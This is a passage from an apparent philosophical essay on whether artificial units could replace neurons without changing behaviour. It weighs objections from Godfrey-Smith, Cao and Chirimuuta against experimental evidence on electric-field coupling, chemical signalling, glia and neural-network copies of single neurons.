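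Godfrey-Smith is not satisfied by Chalmers's appeal to noise, partly because a neuron's own activity keeps changing it, so it never responds to the same stimulus in exactly the same way twice. A copy might stay within the normal range on each operation and still drift away from the original over thousands of them. Including learning in $K_i$ answers only part of this objection, because the bound grows with $T$. However, while the surgery may change how a patient turns out ten years later, so may slight differences in when a person's neurons happen to fire.

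The fading qualia argument can also work when the chips are slightly inaccurate. If Joe's chips run a millisecond slow and he still exclaims about the bright uniforms, then either his experience is still vivid or he is badly wrong about it, and Chalmers finds the second possibility as incredible as before. Godfrey-Smith's objection therefore weakens the claim that Joe's experience is exactly the same as Dave's more than it weakens the claim that Joe's experience hasn't largely faded. The accumulated differences would threaten the second claim only if they were big enough to change what Joe says and believes about the game.

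### A neuron with an input missing from the list

Even very accurate units can't stand in for neurons if the graph leaves out some of the neurons' inputs. *Is the mind a program?* considers whether patterns of spikes are causally closed, meaning that nothing outside the patterns affects how they develop. If they are not, a unit can match its neuron on every signal in the graph and still disturb the network.

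Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches a threshold of 1.00. Its synapses supply 0.95. Ten neighbouring cells with no synapses onto it each add 0.006 through the electric field around them. The total is 1.01, so the neuron fires. Surgeons then replace the neighbours with units that copy their synaptic signals perfectly but produce no field. In the last column of the table, the neuron's input also includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

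| Neighbours replaced | Total input | Fires without noise? | Chance of firing with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | Yes | 58% |
| 1 | 1.004 | Yes | 53% |
| 2 | 0.998 | No | 48% |
| 10 | 0.950 | No | 16% |

Without noise, the first replacement seems to succeed completely. The second unit is just as good as the first, but when the surgeons install it, a neuron they haven't touched stops firing. Testing either unit on its synaptic signals would reveal no fault, because the fault is in the list of signals. One successful replacement, or even many separate ones, therefore doesn't show that the whole series would succeed.

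With noise, the failure is gradual. Each missing field lowers the chance of firing by a few percentage points, which would be hard to notice in one neuron. But the errors are all in the same direction, so they don't average out.

The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on the neuron being close to its threshold. If its synapses contributed 1.20, it would fire whatever its neighbours did. Experiments have to determine how strong such fields are in living tissue and how often they affect when a neuron fires.

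Adding the field to the graph restores the argument. Each unit now has a second output, the field it produces, and a second set of edges leads from it to all the cells that the field affects. With $w_{ij}$ for the strength of the synapse from unit $j$ and $\phi_{ik}$ for the effect on unit $i$ of the field from neighbour $k$, the neuron fires when

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, y_j + \sum_k \phi_{ik} \ge 1$$

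A replacement unit must produce the right field as well as the right spikes. Replacing all ten neighbours with such units leaves the total at 1.01. The induction still works because it does not depend on the edges being synapses.

The repair requires the copies to do much more. Ten field edges for each neuron would add $8.6 \times 10^{11}$ edges to the graph of a human brain. Unlike a spike, which either happens or doesn't, a field varies continuously, depends on distance and the shape of the cell, and exists between spikes as well as during them. The copies must reproduce all of this accurately enough to keep $\varepsilon$ small. The graph may need other signals too. Godfrey-Smith quotes Block on transmitter chemicals that spread slowly through the fluid between cells, and on gap junctions, which are channels that let many kinds of molecule pass directly from one neuron to another. Block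 thought these might be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space, but set the problem aside for the sake of argument.

A partly replaced brain is harder to build than a fully replaced one. While living neurons remain, the chips around them have to produce real fields and release real chemicals. Once all the neurons are gone, the chips can send each other a number that represents the strength of the field. Mogensen raises this kind of worry in a note, saying that replacing single neurons may not be possible even if a complete silicon isomorph is, because neurons and silicon parts would have trouble interacting properly. That would matter a lot for Chalmers's argument, which is about partly replaced brains.

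### Whether small differences fizzle out

Users of the web forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essay discussed Premise 1. A post there had presented neuron replacement as a proof that consciousness survives, starting with someone who is conscious and honestly says so.

One commenter objected that the proof assumed, without defence, that surgeons can change the material without changing the behaviour. This isn't true of physical processes in general. How a plank burns, for example, depends on its being made of wood. Brains are an exception only if there is a level of description, presumably the network of neurons, whose elements could be built from other materials. The commenter cited ephaptic coupling, in which neurons influence each other through electric fields, as a reason to doubt this.

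The post's author saw no assumption here, unless the worry was that the brain might not obey the laws of physics. The commenter replied that those laws cause the problem. Every particle has effects that depend on exactly where it is, so no two different objects affect their surroundings in exactly the same way. An artificial neuron will have a different mass, for instance. Nobody expects that to matter, but this assumes that the difference will "fizzle out" and that the properties that do matter have been copied.

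The author accepted this as an assumption and defended it by arguing that spikes are a strong signal and small physical differences are just noise. The author added that people remain conscious with damaged brains, with split brains and on hallucinogenic drugs, so consciousness can hardly depend on getting every molecule right. The two nearly agreed in the end. The commenter would accept the replacement if the artificial neurons fired at the same times and with the same strength, and carried the same charge when they weren't firing, since this should preserve any effects of the field.

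The plank example shows why the assumption needs stating, but gives us no reason to think it is false. Whether a replacement succeeds depends on what we want to preserve. Gas can replace wood for boiling a kettle, but not for making charcoal. The premise is only that replacements can preserve a brain's behaviour without reproducing every effect of the original neurons.

The author's appeal to spikes is weaker than it looks. If every neuron fires when it should, nothing else is needed to move the muscles. But in the example above, copying the neighbours' spikes was not enough to make the next neuron fire when it should. The author's examples of damaged and drugged brains can't show that small differences leave behaviour unchanged, because those brains do not behave normally. They do suggest that consciousness survives quite large changes in how a brain works, which helps answer the worry that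 a slightly inaccurate copy would feel nothing.

"Fizzle out" has a fairly exact meaning in mathematics. Suppose that a small disturbance is multiplied by $\lambda$ every millisecond, so that a disturbance of size $\delta$ has size $\delta\lambda^t$ after $t$ milliseconds. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, it falls below a thousandth of its original size within 66 milliseconds. Even if the copies add a new error of size $e$ at every step, the total never exceeds

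$$e + 0.9e + 0.81e + \cdots = \frac{e}{1 - 0.9} = 10e$$

so the errors don't build up over a lifetime as the worst-case bound allows. If $\lambda$ is 1.1, however, the disturbance grows a thousandfold in 73 milliseconds, and the defender has to fall back on Chalmers's reply that the brain might have ended up there anyway. The same brain could do both. A slight change in a neuron's voltage may vanish if the neuron is far from its threshold, but if the neuron is close to it, the change may add or remove a whole spike.

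Another participant in the discussion thought the assumption was guaranteed, because the laws of physics are computable and a computer can therefore reproduce any neuron's input-output behaviour. Computability does guarantee that a suitable program exists, given a complete list of inputs and outputs, but someone would still have to obtain that list, and a device running the program might not keep up with the neurons around it.

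### Cao on function and material

The more influences the graph includes, the easier premise 1 is to accept, and the harder it is to satisfy premise 2, which requires another material that can copy each unit. Cao's case against silicon brains rests on this trade-off. Let $L$ be a list of a neuron's inputs and outputs, and let $M(L)$ be the set of materials from which one could build a unit that matches the neuron on everything in $L$. If $L'$ includes everything in $L$ and more, then

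$$M(L') \subseteq M(L)$$

because a material that meets the longer list also meets the shorter one. A doorstop can be a wedge of wood, a lump of rubber or a brick, but if it also has to float, the brick will not do.

Defenders of substrate independence usually imagine neurons as units that take in electrical signals and either fire or don't. Cao argues that neuroscience has shown many other kinds of brain activity to be essential too. No evolutionary pressure kept a cell's signalling separate from the processes that keep it alive, so the two are thoroughly mixed. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them. An artificial neuron can't easily substitute a similar molecule for one of these chemicals. Neurons respond to both adenosine and guanosine, for instance, but the effects of the two only partly overlap. The right unit may not even be the whole neuron,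 since a single dendrite can sometimes release transmitter locally with little effect on the rest of the cell.

Unlike Block, Cao argues that function leaves very little choice of material. Her example is the brain's colour, which has no function. Yet probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green functional duplicate would break the laws of nature. The same may be true of a silicon duplicate. This objection applies only to the existence claim, and Cao says it is compatible with organisational invariance.

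The formula shows only that adding requirements can't make more materials suitable, not how fast the choice shrinks. Ten more requirements that silicon can meet wouldn't rule it out, but one that it can't meet would. Cao's conclusion depends on which signals a unit has to reproduce, and her argument is best read as an empirical bet, much like Putnam's original bet that creatures with very different bodies could share the same mental states. She is more optimistic about narrow abilities, such as recognising objects under controlled conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter to them.

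She also warns against what the philosopher William Wimsatt called interface determinism, the assumption that all that matters about a system is what crosses the boundary between it and its environment. The proof by induction seems to support this assumption, since a unit's insides made no difference to the rest of the network. But the proof starts with a boundary and a complete list of what crosses it, and in a living brain researchers would have to establish both. A neuron's boundary is a membrane full of channels and receptors, surrounded by fluid, glial cells and blood vessels, all of which may affect it. Someone who has decided in advance that only spikes cross the boundary will build a unit that passes every test for spikes but may leave out something else, as the units without fields did.

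Cao attributes to Aizawa and Gillett the reply that a copy can make up for a difference in one place with an adjustment in another. In the field example, the surgeons might replace all ten neighbours with fieldless units and strengthen the neuron's synapses so that they supply 1.01 instead of 0.95. This works as long as all ten fields would have been present. If only five neighbours would have been active, the original total would have been 0.98, too little for the neuron to fire, but the adjusted synapses would still supply 1.01. A fixed adjustment can replace a constant influence but not one that varies and so carries information. To replace a varying influence, the unit needs access to whatever the field depended on, which means adding edges to the graph.

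A more general reply is to make the copy more detailed, as Chalmers does with glial cells. Mitchell Porter makes the same point in a comment on Parra (2025), in *It’s time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*. Porter has doubts about computational theories of mind, but says that the extra processes in neurons don't refute them and only require a simulation "a little more fine-grained" than people used to think necessary.

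In principle this seems right, because we can add any influence we can describe to the list. The finished artificial brain also doesn't need the original brain's chemicals. Adenosine and guanosine have different effects because neurons have different receptors for them, and when no neurons are left, two different digital signals will work just as well. The artificial brain needs real chemicals only where it meets the living body, for example to control blood vessels.

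Parra answers that Porter's argument depends heavily on the words "a little more". The physical medium determines how fast a process can run, and speed is part of function. A self-driving car that takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian can't replace one that takes milliseconds. Past a certain level of detail, Parra argues, simulating even some simple systems would take longer than the age of the universe. Cao has a more specific version of this worry. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computing, and a cell contains a vast number of proteins. If the simulation is enough orders of magnitude less efficient than the original, no device that fits in the available space could run it fast enough, even though it is computable.

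A replacement unit only has to reproduce $K_i$, which may not require simulating a neuron protein by protein. A gas contains far too many molecules to simulate, yet a few quantities such as pressure and temperature predict most of what it does to its container. A few quantities may likewise predict the effects of much of a neuron's chemistry, particularly since noise prevents the brain from relying on the finest details. The unit also needn't run a simulation if some other physical process responds in the right way. Cao's estimates of what a simulation would require count against artificial neurons only to the extent that a neuron's outputs depend on molecular detail that no shorter description captures.

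In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that is rich enough to account for its behaviour and that one could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material. A description in terms of spikes is easy to implement but may not account for what the brain does, while a description of every molecule would account for it but may be impossible to implement. Chirimuuta argues that brains are probably not practically medium independent, because evolution favours solutions that use little energy, and these exploit the particular properties of the available material. A human brain runs on about 17 watts, whereas a large computing cluster can use 2 million watts.

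That comparison is suggestive, but the cluster does different work from a brain, so it doesn't show what resources an artificial neuron would need. Chirimuuta also grants that a computation is impossible under the laws of nature only if it needs resources on something like a cosmic scale, such as a computer the size of a planet. Needing a lot of resources, but less than that, suggests that nobody will perform the surgery, but the replacement argument doesn't require anyone to perform it.

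Chirimuuta reports an objection from Drayson, who thinks that critics like Cao misunderstand what it means for computation to be independent of its medium. Drayson accepts that the physical properties of neurons affect how they process information, but argues that a computation is a formal system, which doesn't depend on any particular material. Chirimuuta replies that this makes the claim true by definition and leaves open whether the brain implements a formal system. A successful computer model of some neurons is a description that leaves out details, and its success doesn't show that those details are irrelevant to the brain. For neuron replacement, Chirimuuta's argument is stronger, because a definition of computation can't establish what the surgeons need to know, which is whether a device made of another material would do what the neuron did.

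The more detailed copy answers Cao if it is physically possible, but it also limits what the argument can support. If a unit has to reproduce electric fields and dozens of chemical signals before the patient behaves normally, the fading qualia argument would apply only to machines organised like the brain at that level of detail. It would not show that a network copying only the spikes and synapses is conscious, because such a network would not be the brain's functional isomorph. Cao notes that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes us towards a theory on which only biological systems have minds. A functionalist can accept that result without singling out silicon, which would be ruled out because, like wood or brick, it couldn't perform the required functions.

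## Experiments on signals that travel outside the synapses

In the example above, a neuron failed to fire because electric fields were missing, but the strengths of those fields were invented, and real fields might be too weak to matter. Laboratory work suggests that real fields are strong enough to shift the timing of spikes, though researchers still dispute how much this matters in a healthy brain. There is less doubt that glia and chemicals that drift between cells can change what neurons do and how an animal behaves. A graph whose only edges are synapses leaves out these influences.

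### How a weak field shifts a spike

When current flows into a neuron at one point, it flows out at another and returns through the salty fluid around the cell. This makes the voltage in the fluid vary from place to place, which is to say that there is an electric field. Whether a neuron fires depends on the voltage across its membrane, the inside voltage minus the outside voltage:

$$V_m = V_i - V_e$$

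A change in $V_e$ therefore affects the neuron even if nothing arrives at its synapses. This is how ephaptic coupling works.

If the tissue conducts equally well in all directions, a current $I$ from a small source produces a voltage at distance $r$ of

$$V_e = \frac{\rho I}{4\pi r}$$

where $\rho$, the resistivity of the tissue, is about 3 ohm-metres. A current of 100 nanoamperes gives about 0.24 millivolts at a tenth of a millimetre, and a field there of about 2.4 volts per metre (V/m). Doubling the distance halves the voltage and quarters the field. A neuron's own field fades faster still, because the currents entering and leaving the cell largely cancel each other's effects at a distance. Fields of this strength across a stretch of tissue come from many cells acting together, so a surgeon who replaced one neuron with a unit that had no field would hardly change the field at all.

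In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011), Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues measured what such fields do to single cells. They placed up to 12 electrodes in and around pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in slices of young rats' brains, and blocked the synapses with drugs. One electrode passed an oscillating current, which produced average fields of 0.7 to 5.9 V/m. In cells that were not firing, the membrane voltage moved by less than half a millivolt. A resting cell's voltage must rise by about 25 millivolts before it fires, so these fields could not have made one fire by themselves.

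The experimenters then injected a steady current into 25 cells to make them fire two to four times a second. The field changed the timing of the spikes but not their number. When the field oscillated once a second, 0.74 V/m was enough to have a detectable effect. At 30 cycles a second, it took about 5.6 V/m.

Half a millivolt can matter because a neuron near its threshold needs only a little more to fire. If the voltage is climbing at a rate $dV/dt$, an extra voltage $\Delta V$ brings the spike forward by roughly

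$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta V}{dV/dt}$$

A cell that takes 100 milliseconds to climb the last 10 millivolts to its firing threshold will fire 5 milliseconds early if a field adds 0.5 millivolts. If a burst of synaptic input drives the cell up the same 10 millivolts in 2 milliseconds, the spike comes only a tenth of a millisecond early. The steady current in this experiment made the cells climb slowly, so the field shifted their spikes more than it would have during such a burst.

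The fields biased the timing of spikes only modestly, although the abstract says they can "strongly entrain" them. On a scale from 0 (spikes spread evenly over the field's cycle) to 1 (all spikes at the same point in the cycle), the bias rose from 0.046 with the weakest field to 0.145 with the strongest. If the firing rate varies smoothly over the cycle, 0.145 means that spikes are about 29 per cent more common than average at the peak and 29 per cent less common at the opposite point. When four neighbouring cells were recorded together, the same slow field shifted the spikes of all four towards the same part of the cycle, although no synapses were working. This may be the more important result, because a bias too small to matter in one cell could matter if thousands of cells share it.

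Different kinds of neuron also respond differently to electric fields. In *Cell class-specific electric field entrainment of neural activity* (2023), Lee, Kozalakis and colleagues applied oscillating fields very close to individual cells. The Allen Institute's *Zapping the right brain cells* reports that, in mouse and human tissue, excitatory neurons synchronised with both slow and fast fields, while inhibitory neurons responded mainly to fast ones. An artificial neuron would need the same sensitivity as the kind of cell it replaced.

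### Fields in a working network

Blocking the synapses isolates the field's effect on a cell, but it also removes the network that might amplify a small effect. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, left the synapses working. Their slices of ferret visual cortex produced a slow oscillation, in which neurons alternate together between silence and activity, as in deep sleep. Weak fields strengthened this rhythm and synchronized it with the field. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* gives the threshold for these effects as 0.5 V/m.

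A computer model helped explain why such a weak field could do this. According to *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, the field nudges many connected neurons in the same direction at once, and their synapses pass the effect on. Steady fields of 0.5 to 4 V/m sped up the oscillation by shortening the silent periods.

Fröhlich and McCormick also came close to testing what would happen if neurons lost their fields and kept their synapses. They monitored the slice's activity and applied a field calculated from it in real time. The rhythm became more regular when the applied field added to the slice's own field, and less regular when it opposed it. Replacing neurons with units that had perfect synaptic signals but no fields would be something like applying the opposing field. The slice result suggests that this would disturb the timing of the network's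 activity, at least in a state like deep sleep, in which huge numbers of neurons act together. We can't tell from this how much it would disturb a waking brain, whose neurons are much less synchronised and produce weaker combined fields.

### Activity that crosses a cut

In these experiments the field altered activity that something else had started. Dominique Durand's group at Case Western Reserve University goes further, claiming that the brain's own fields can make neurons fire. Durand writes in *Neural WiFi* that this work began when the group removed calcium from the fluid around slices of tissue, which stops synapses from releasing their transmitter, and found that waves of activity still travelled through the tissue at about 0.1 metres per second. Drugs that block gap junctions did not stop the waves either. *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate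 non-synaptically* (Chiang et al., 2019) reports that the waves, recorded in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, travel at the same speed with or without synaptic transmission.

To test whether fields carried the waves, the group built a device that measured the field at one place and generated an opposite field to cancel it. The waves stopped there. The group also cut slices in two, and waves still passed from one half to the other if the gap was no wider than 0.4 millimetres.

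Potassium diffuses far too slowly to carry the wave across a cut, although active neurons release it and it makes their neighbours more excitable. Diffusion over a distance $x$ takes roughly $x^2/2D$, where $D$, the diffusion coefficient, is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ square metres per second for potassium in water. Crossing 0.4 millimetres would therefore take about 40 seconds, whereas a wave moving at 0.1 metres per second covers that distance in 4 milliseconds. The field spreads almost instantly, and the wave's slower pace would reflect the time each group of neurons takes to respond and produce its own field.

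*Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, a study of slow oscillations in cortical slices, also found that activity on one side of a complete cut could influence the rhythm on the other side if the cortical layers lined up. In *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction*, a laser set off waves of 5 to 50 cycles a second in six hippocampal slices, and the waves also crossed a cut, at about 0.1 metres per second.

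In *Theta waves, neural spikes and seizures can propagate by ephaptic coupling*, Subramanian, Chiang and colleagues (2022) made the cut in living animals. They injected the hippocampus of four anaesthetised rats with a drug that causes epileptic activity, and cut the tissue between their recording electrodes. Activity crossed the cut in 54 per cent of the brief bursts between seizures and 70 per cent of the seizures. An insulating layer in the cut blocked both. An insulator would block potassium too, so this result alone does not show whether an electric field or potassium carried the signal. But the cut did not slow the activity, whereas it would have if the signal had depended on a chemical diffusing across.

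These experiments are good evidence that fields can recruit neurons across a small gap, but weaker evidence about healthy brains. The bursts that crossed were mostly large and brief, as one would expect if only intense, synchronised activity produces a strong enough field. Theta waves, a normal rhythm of the hippocampus, also crossed, but in drugged and anaesthetised rats. Durand writes that the function of these self-propagating waves "is still a mystery". Weiss and Faber (2010), in *Field Effects in the CNS Play Functional Roles*, had already noted that field effects were well established in epilepsy but less clear in the healthy brain.

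### Fields in living brains

The fields in the slice experiments were about as strong as the brain's own. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* cites measurements of 1 to 10 V/m in living brains, and Anastassiou and colleagues put typical fields below 5 V/m. Fields reach about 1 to 2 V/m during theta waves in the hippocampus and slow oscillations in the cortex, according to *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms*.

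That last study found no effect from passing current through the scalps of human patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The strongest field across the electrodes was only 0.16 V/m, so the result doesn't show that the brain's own fields, which are several times stronger, have no effect. In living ferrets, *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations* reports that fields below 0.5 V/m influenced when neurons fired. A 2025 review, *Neuroplastic effects of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS)*, puts the threshold at about 0.3 V/m for at least some neurons.

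The effect of an electric field depends on more than its strength. *Layers of the monkey visual cortex are selectively modulated during electrical stimulation*, published in 2025, found no change in the combined electrical activity of layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, where the field was strongest, at about 2.5 V/m in one monkey and 2.8 V/m in the other. It did find changes elsewhere in the cortex, where the field was weaker. *Somatodendritic orientation determines tDCS-induced neuromodulation of Purkinje cell activity in awake mice*, also published in 2025, found that the effect of a current on Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, depended on which way the cells pointed. Adding fields to the graph therefore takes more than one number for the field at each neuron. The unit's rule has to reflect how the original cell lay in the field and how its membrane responded.

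All of these studies apply a field from outside. Finding out what the brain's own field does is much harder, because the same activity produces both the field and the synaptic signals. Neuroscience News' *Electric Fields are Pivotal in Encoding Memories* describes an attempt with monkeys that had to remember a location. Electric fields reliably represented the transfer of information between two brain regions, while neural activity did not. But the researchers calculated the fields from recordings using a model, and did not alter the fields. A calculated field could track the transfer better simply because it averages over many neurons and is less noisy than the activity of a few.

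In 1951 Karl Lashley and colleagues tried to alter the field by putting strips of gold foil and gold pins into the visual cortex of monkeys to disrupt the flow of current. The animals' vision was undisturbed. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, blame this experiment for decades of neglect and argue that metal at the surface could not have removed fields that permeate the tissue. They favour theories that place consciousness in the brain's field, and they describe the recent evidence in stronger terms ("definitive", "unambiguous") than it supports. But their criticism of Lashley is fair, because a few pieces of metal distort only the field near them. The experiment still shows that vision can tolerate some distortion of the field.

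### Cells that are built to use fields

The clearest examples of an electric field serving a normal function are in a few specialised structures. In the cerebellum, the ending of a basket cell forms a cap around the part of a Purkinje cell where spikes begin. The cap confines the current, so a spike in the basket cell makes the fluid there briefly more positive. Membrane voltage is the voltage inside the cell minus the voltage outside, so this lowers the Purkinje cell's membrane voltage and inhibits its firing before any transmitter could act. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons*, a modelling study from 2025, compares this with a similar arrangement around the Mauthner cell, a neuron that triggers escape movements in fish. The effect reaches a few micrometres and lasts about a millisecond. Replacing a basket cell with an artificial unit that released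 only transmitter would remove this fast inhibition.

Ordinary neurons have no such caps, but their axons often run close together. Striebel, Habibey and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Human Neural Circuits Printed with Single-Cell Precision*, placed up to four human neurons, grown from stem cells, in moulded chambers whose channels guided the axons into a bundle. Spikes travelled more slowly where the axons were bundled than where they ran separately, and circuits with more neurons fired more synchronously. Drugs that block excitatory synapses or gap junctions did not significantly change the spikes' speed. When some cells in a circuit died, the surviving cells' spikes sped up again.

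A build-up of ions in the channel might also slow the spikes. The researchers think this unlikely because the axons filled only about 2 per cent of the channel, which left plenty of fluid to dilute the ions. But that much fluid also lets the axons' currents flow easily away from their neighbours, which should weaken the fields, unless the axons were pressed tightly together. The researchers accept that an important role for ephaptic coupling in living brains "remains to be proven". In *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, Jæger and Tveito (2026) likewise found that simulated neighbouring pyramidal cells shifted the timing of each other's spikes, and they describe the physiological significance of such effects as still under debate.

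In most of these experiments an electrode produced the effective field, so they give no reason to think that only living tissue could produce the right fields. A neuron responds to the voltage around it, whatever the source, and the contributions of different sources add up. An artificial unit that passed the right currents through the right points in the fluid would have the same effect as the cell it replaced. The difficulty is in the engineering, because currents leave a neuron all along its branches and a compact chip would have to imitate that shape.

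### Chemicals that spread through the fluid

Neurons also release chemicals that drift beyond the synapse and act on any cell with a suitable receptor, a process called volume transmission. These chemicals include neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, and neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Their receptors typically start a chain of reactions inside the cell, rather than opening an ion channel directly as many synaptic receptors do. These reactions may change how easily the cell fires, how much transmitter it releases or how readily its synapses strengthen, often for seconds or minutes.

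Researchers agree that neuromodulators affect spiking under normal conditions. The brainstem cells that supply much of the brain with noradrenaline fire steadily during waking and almost stop in dreaming sleep. Many psychiatric drugs work by changing how neuromodulators act. It is often unclear how far a given release spreads and which cells it reaches.

Nitric oxide shows how much depends on the details. It is a gas that neurons make when needed, and it passes straight through membranes, so it can reach cells that have no synapse with the sender. Inside them, it activates an enzyme whose product can alter ion channels and the release of transmitter. If the gas diffuses with coefficient $D$ and the tissue destroys it at rate $k$, its concentration at distance $r$ from a small, steady source is proportional to

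$$\frac{e^{-r/\lambda}}{r}, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{D/k}$$

With $D$ at about 3,000 square micrometres per second, a half-life of 10 milliseconds gives a $\lambda$ of about 7 micrometres, which covers only the nearest synapses. A half-life of one second gives about 66 micrometres, and the gas would reach many whole cells. Estimates of the half-life in living tissue have ranged from milliseconds to seconds, so researchers have disagreed about whether nitric oxide signals only locally or across many cells.

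The graph can also include diffusion, but a chemical stays in the fluid after the cell stops releasing it, so part of what determines the brain's next state lies outside every neuron. To account for this, the graph can treat small volumes of fluid as extra nodes, each with a concentration as its state, or the receiving unit can store a record of what its neighbours released and when.

### Measured signals against the wiring diagram of a worm

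The best test of a graph that contains only synapses comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. Researchers have mapped the synapses and gap junctions of all 302 neurons in the adult hermaphrodite. If this map, called a connectome, were enough, researchers should be able to use it to predict how activating one neuron affects every other neuron.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording calcium, a sign of activity, in the others with a microscope. They measured the strength and timing of signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons, and whether the signals excited or inhibited the receiving neuron. The results differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy.

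A mismatch like this could have two causes. A connectome shows where the synapses are but not how strong they are in operation, and often not whether they excite or inhibit, so the models may have included the right connections but misjudged their effects. Or neurons may communicate through connections that the anatomy does not show. To distinguish these causes, Randi and colleagues tested mutant worms with a defect in releasing the contents of dense-core vesicles, the packets in which cells store neuropeptides. The mutants lacked some of the signals seen in normal worms, often between neurons with no direct wired connection. Some of these signals took less than a second, although people usually think of neuropeptide signalling as slow. Signalling outside the synapses therefore accounts for at least part of the mismatch.

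A response between two unconnected neurons doesn't by itself show that a signal travelled outside the synapses. In *TWISP*, which describes a worm strain made for such experiments, activating the left AIY neuron produced large responses in both AIM neurons, although AIY has no known direct synapse onto AIM. The signal might have travelled through the fluid outside the cells, or through synapses by way of a third neuron. The mutants help distinguish these possibilities because they remove one route and leave the others largely in place.

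Maps of the chemical routes now exist as well. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) uses data on gene activity to work out which neurons produce each neuromodulator and which have receptors for it. A few hubs in this network broadcast to a large number of other cells, and its links overlap little with the synaptic ones. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) does the same for neuropeptides, using laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. That network is much denser than the wiring diagram. Both maps show only where a signal could pass. Many of their links may carry nothing, because a neuron with the right receptor may be too far from the source, or the source may seldom release the chemical.

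These results are strong evidence against the idea that a map of synapses is a complete graph of even a very small nervous system, but they don't count against premise 1, which allows any kind of edge. Bentley and colleagues describe the worm's nervous system as a graph with several layers, one for synapses, one for gap junctions and others for the chemicals. The results are also a limited guide to human brains, because most of the worm's neurons respond in a graded way instead of firing spikes like ours, and the worm is so small that a chemical can cross much of its head quickly. In a human brain, diffusion alone would take far longer than a second to carry a peptide from one region to another.

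### Glia that change behaviour

Astrocytes are glial cells with fine branches that surround many synapses. They don't fire spikes, but their calcium levels rise and fall in response to chemicals that neurons release. For a long time it was unclear whether these changes affected an animal's behavior.

In 2016 Zhiguo Ma and colleagues reported experiments on fruit fly larvae in *Neuromodulators signal through astrocytes to alter neural circuit activity and behaviour*. Certain neurons release tyramine and octopamine, which are relatives of noradrenaline. These chemicals raised calcium in astrocytes, which then silenced neurons that produce dopamine. When the researchers disabled either of two proteins only in the astrocytes, the calcium signals failed, and the larvae behaved differently when they followed a smell or were touched. The chemicals' effect on the dopamine neurons therefore depended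 on the astrocytes, although it had seemed to be direct.

*Glia accumulate evidence that actions are futile and suppress unsuccessful behavior*, published by Yu Mu and colleagues in 2019, reports a similar chain in young zebrafish. Each fish swam in a virtual environment. When the researchers stopped the scene from moving in response to its swimming, the fish struggled for tens of seconds and then gave up for a while. Neurons that release noradrenaline responded to each failed attempt, and calcium built up in the astrocytes as the failures continued. The researchers destroyed astrocytes in some fish and artificially activated them in others, which showed that the astrocytes were a cause of the giving up.

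In both animals, the effect on behaviour is large and occurs in healthy nervous systems. In mammals, researchers have argued for decades about which chemicals astrocytes release under normal conditions and how much these affect neurons. *Calcium Dynamics in Astrocyte-Neuron Communication from Intracellular to Extracellular Signaling*, a review, suggests that astrocytes also influence neurons more quickly, through electric and ionic fields on the timescale of a spike. This proposal is much more speculative than slow chemical signalling.

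Chalmers's version of the surgery already allows for glia as components. The zebrafish astrocytes would be simple components in one respect, because a node could reproduce the main result by keeping a decaying count of failed attempts and suppressing swimming when the count passed some threshold. But while any living astrocytes remained, the artificial neurons would also have to release the right chemicals. If the surgeons replaced the fish's noradrenaline neurons with chips that sent perfect spikes but released no noradrenaline, the astrocytes would not register the failed attempts, and the fish would probably go on struggling long after a normal one had stopped.

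## Experiments that copy single neurons and connect the copies to living tissue

Premise 2 requires a device that receives and sends every signal the graph has to include, as a neuron does. Nobody has built such a device for any neuron in a mammal's brain, but researchers have achieved parts of this separately. They have trained artificial networks to reproduce the spikes of a simulated neuron, fitted circuits to the voltage of real ones, and wired electronic neurons into the nervous systems of lobsters.

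### Networks that imitate a simulated neuron

In the earlier example of the missing fields, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If real neurons did nothing more, they would be easy to copy. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much more a detailed simulated neuron does by finding how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate it. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, each of which passes on a number that depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. Training adjusts the weights. The researchers gave the networks the spikes arriving at every synapse of the simulated neuron and trained them to predict in which milliseconds the neuron would fire.

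The researchers began with an integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simple model that sums its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit, meaning one unit between the input and the output, could copy it. They then tried a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, which included the cell's branching dendrites and a dozen ion channels in each stretch of dendrite. Ordinary networks failed to copy this model, however wide or deep the researchers made them. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same set of filters to each successive stretch of input, succeeded with seven hidden layers of 128 channels each.

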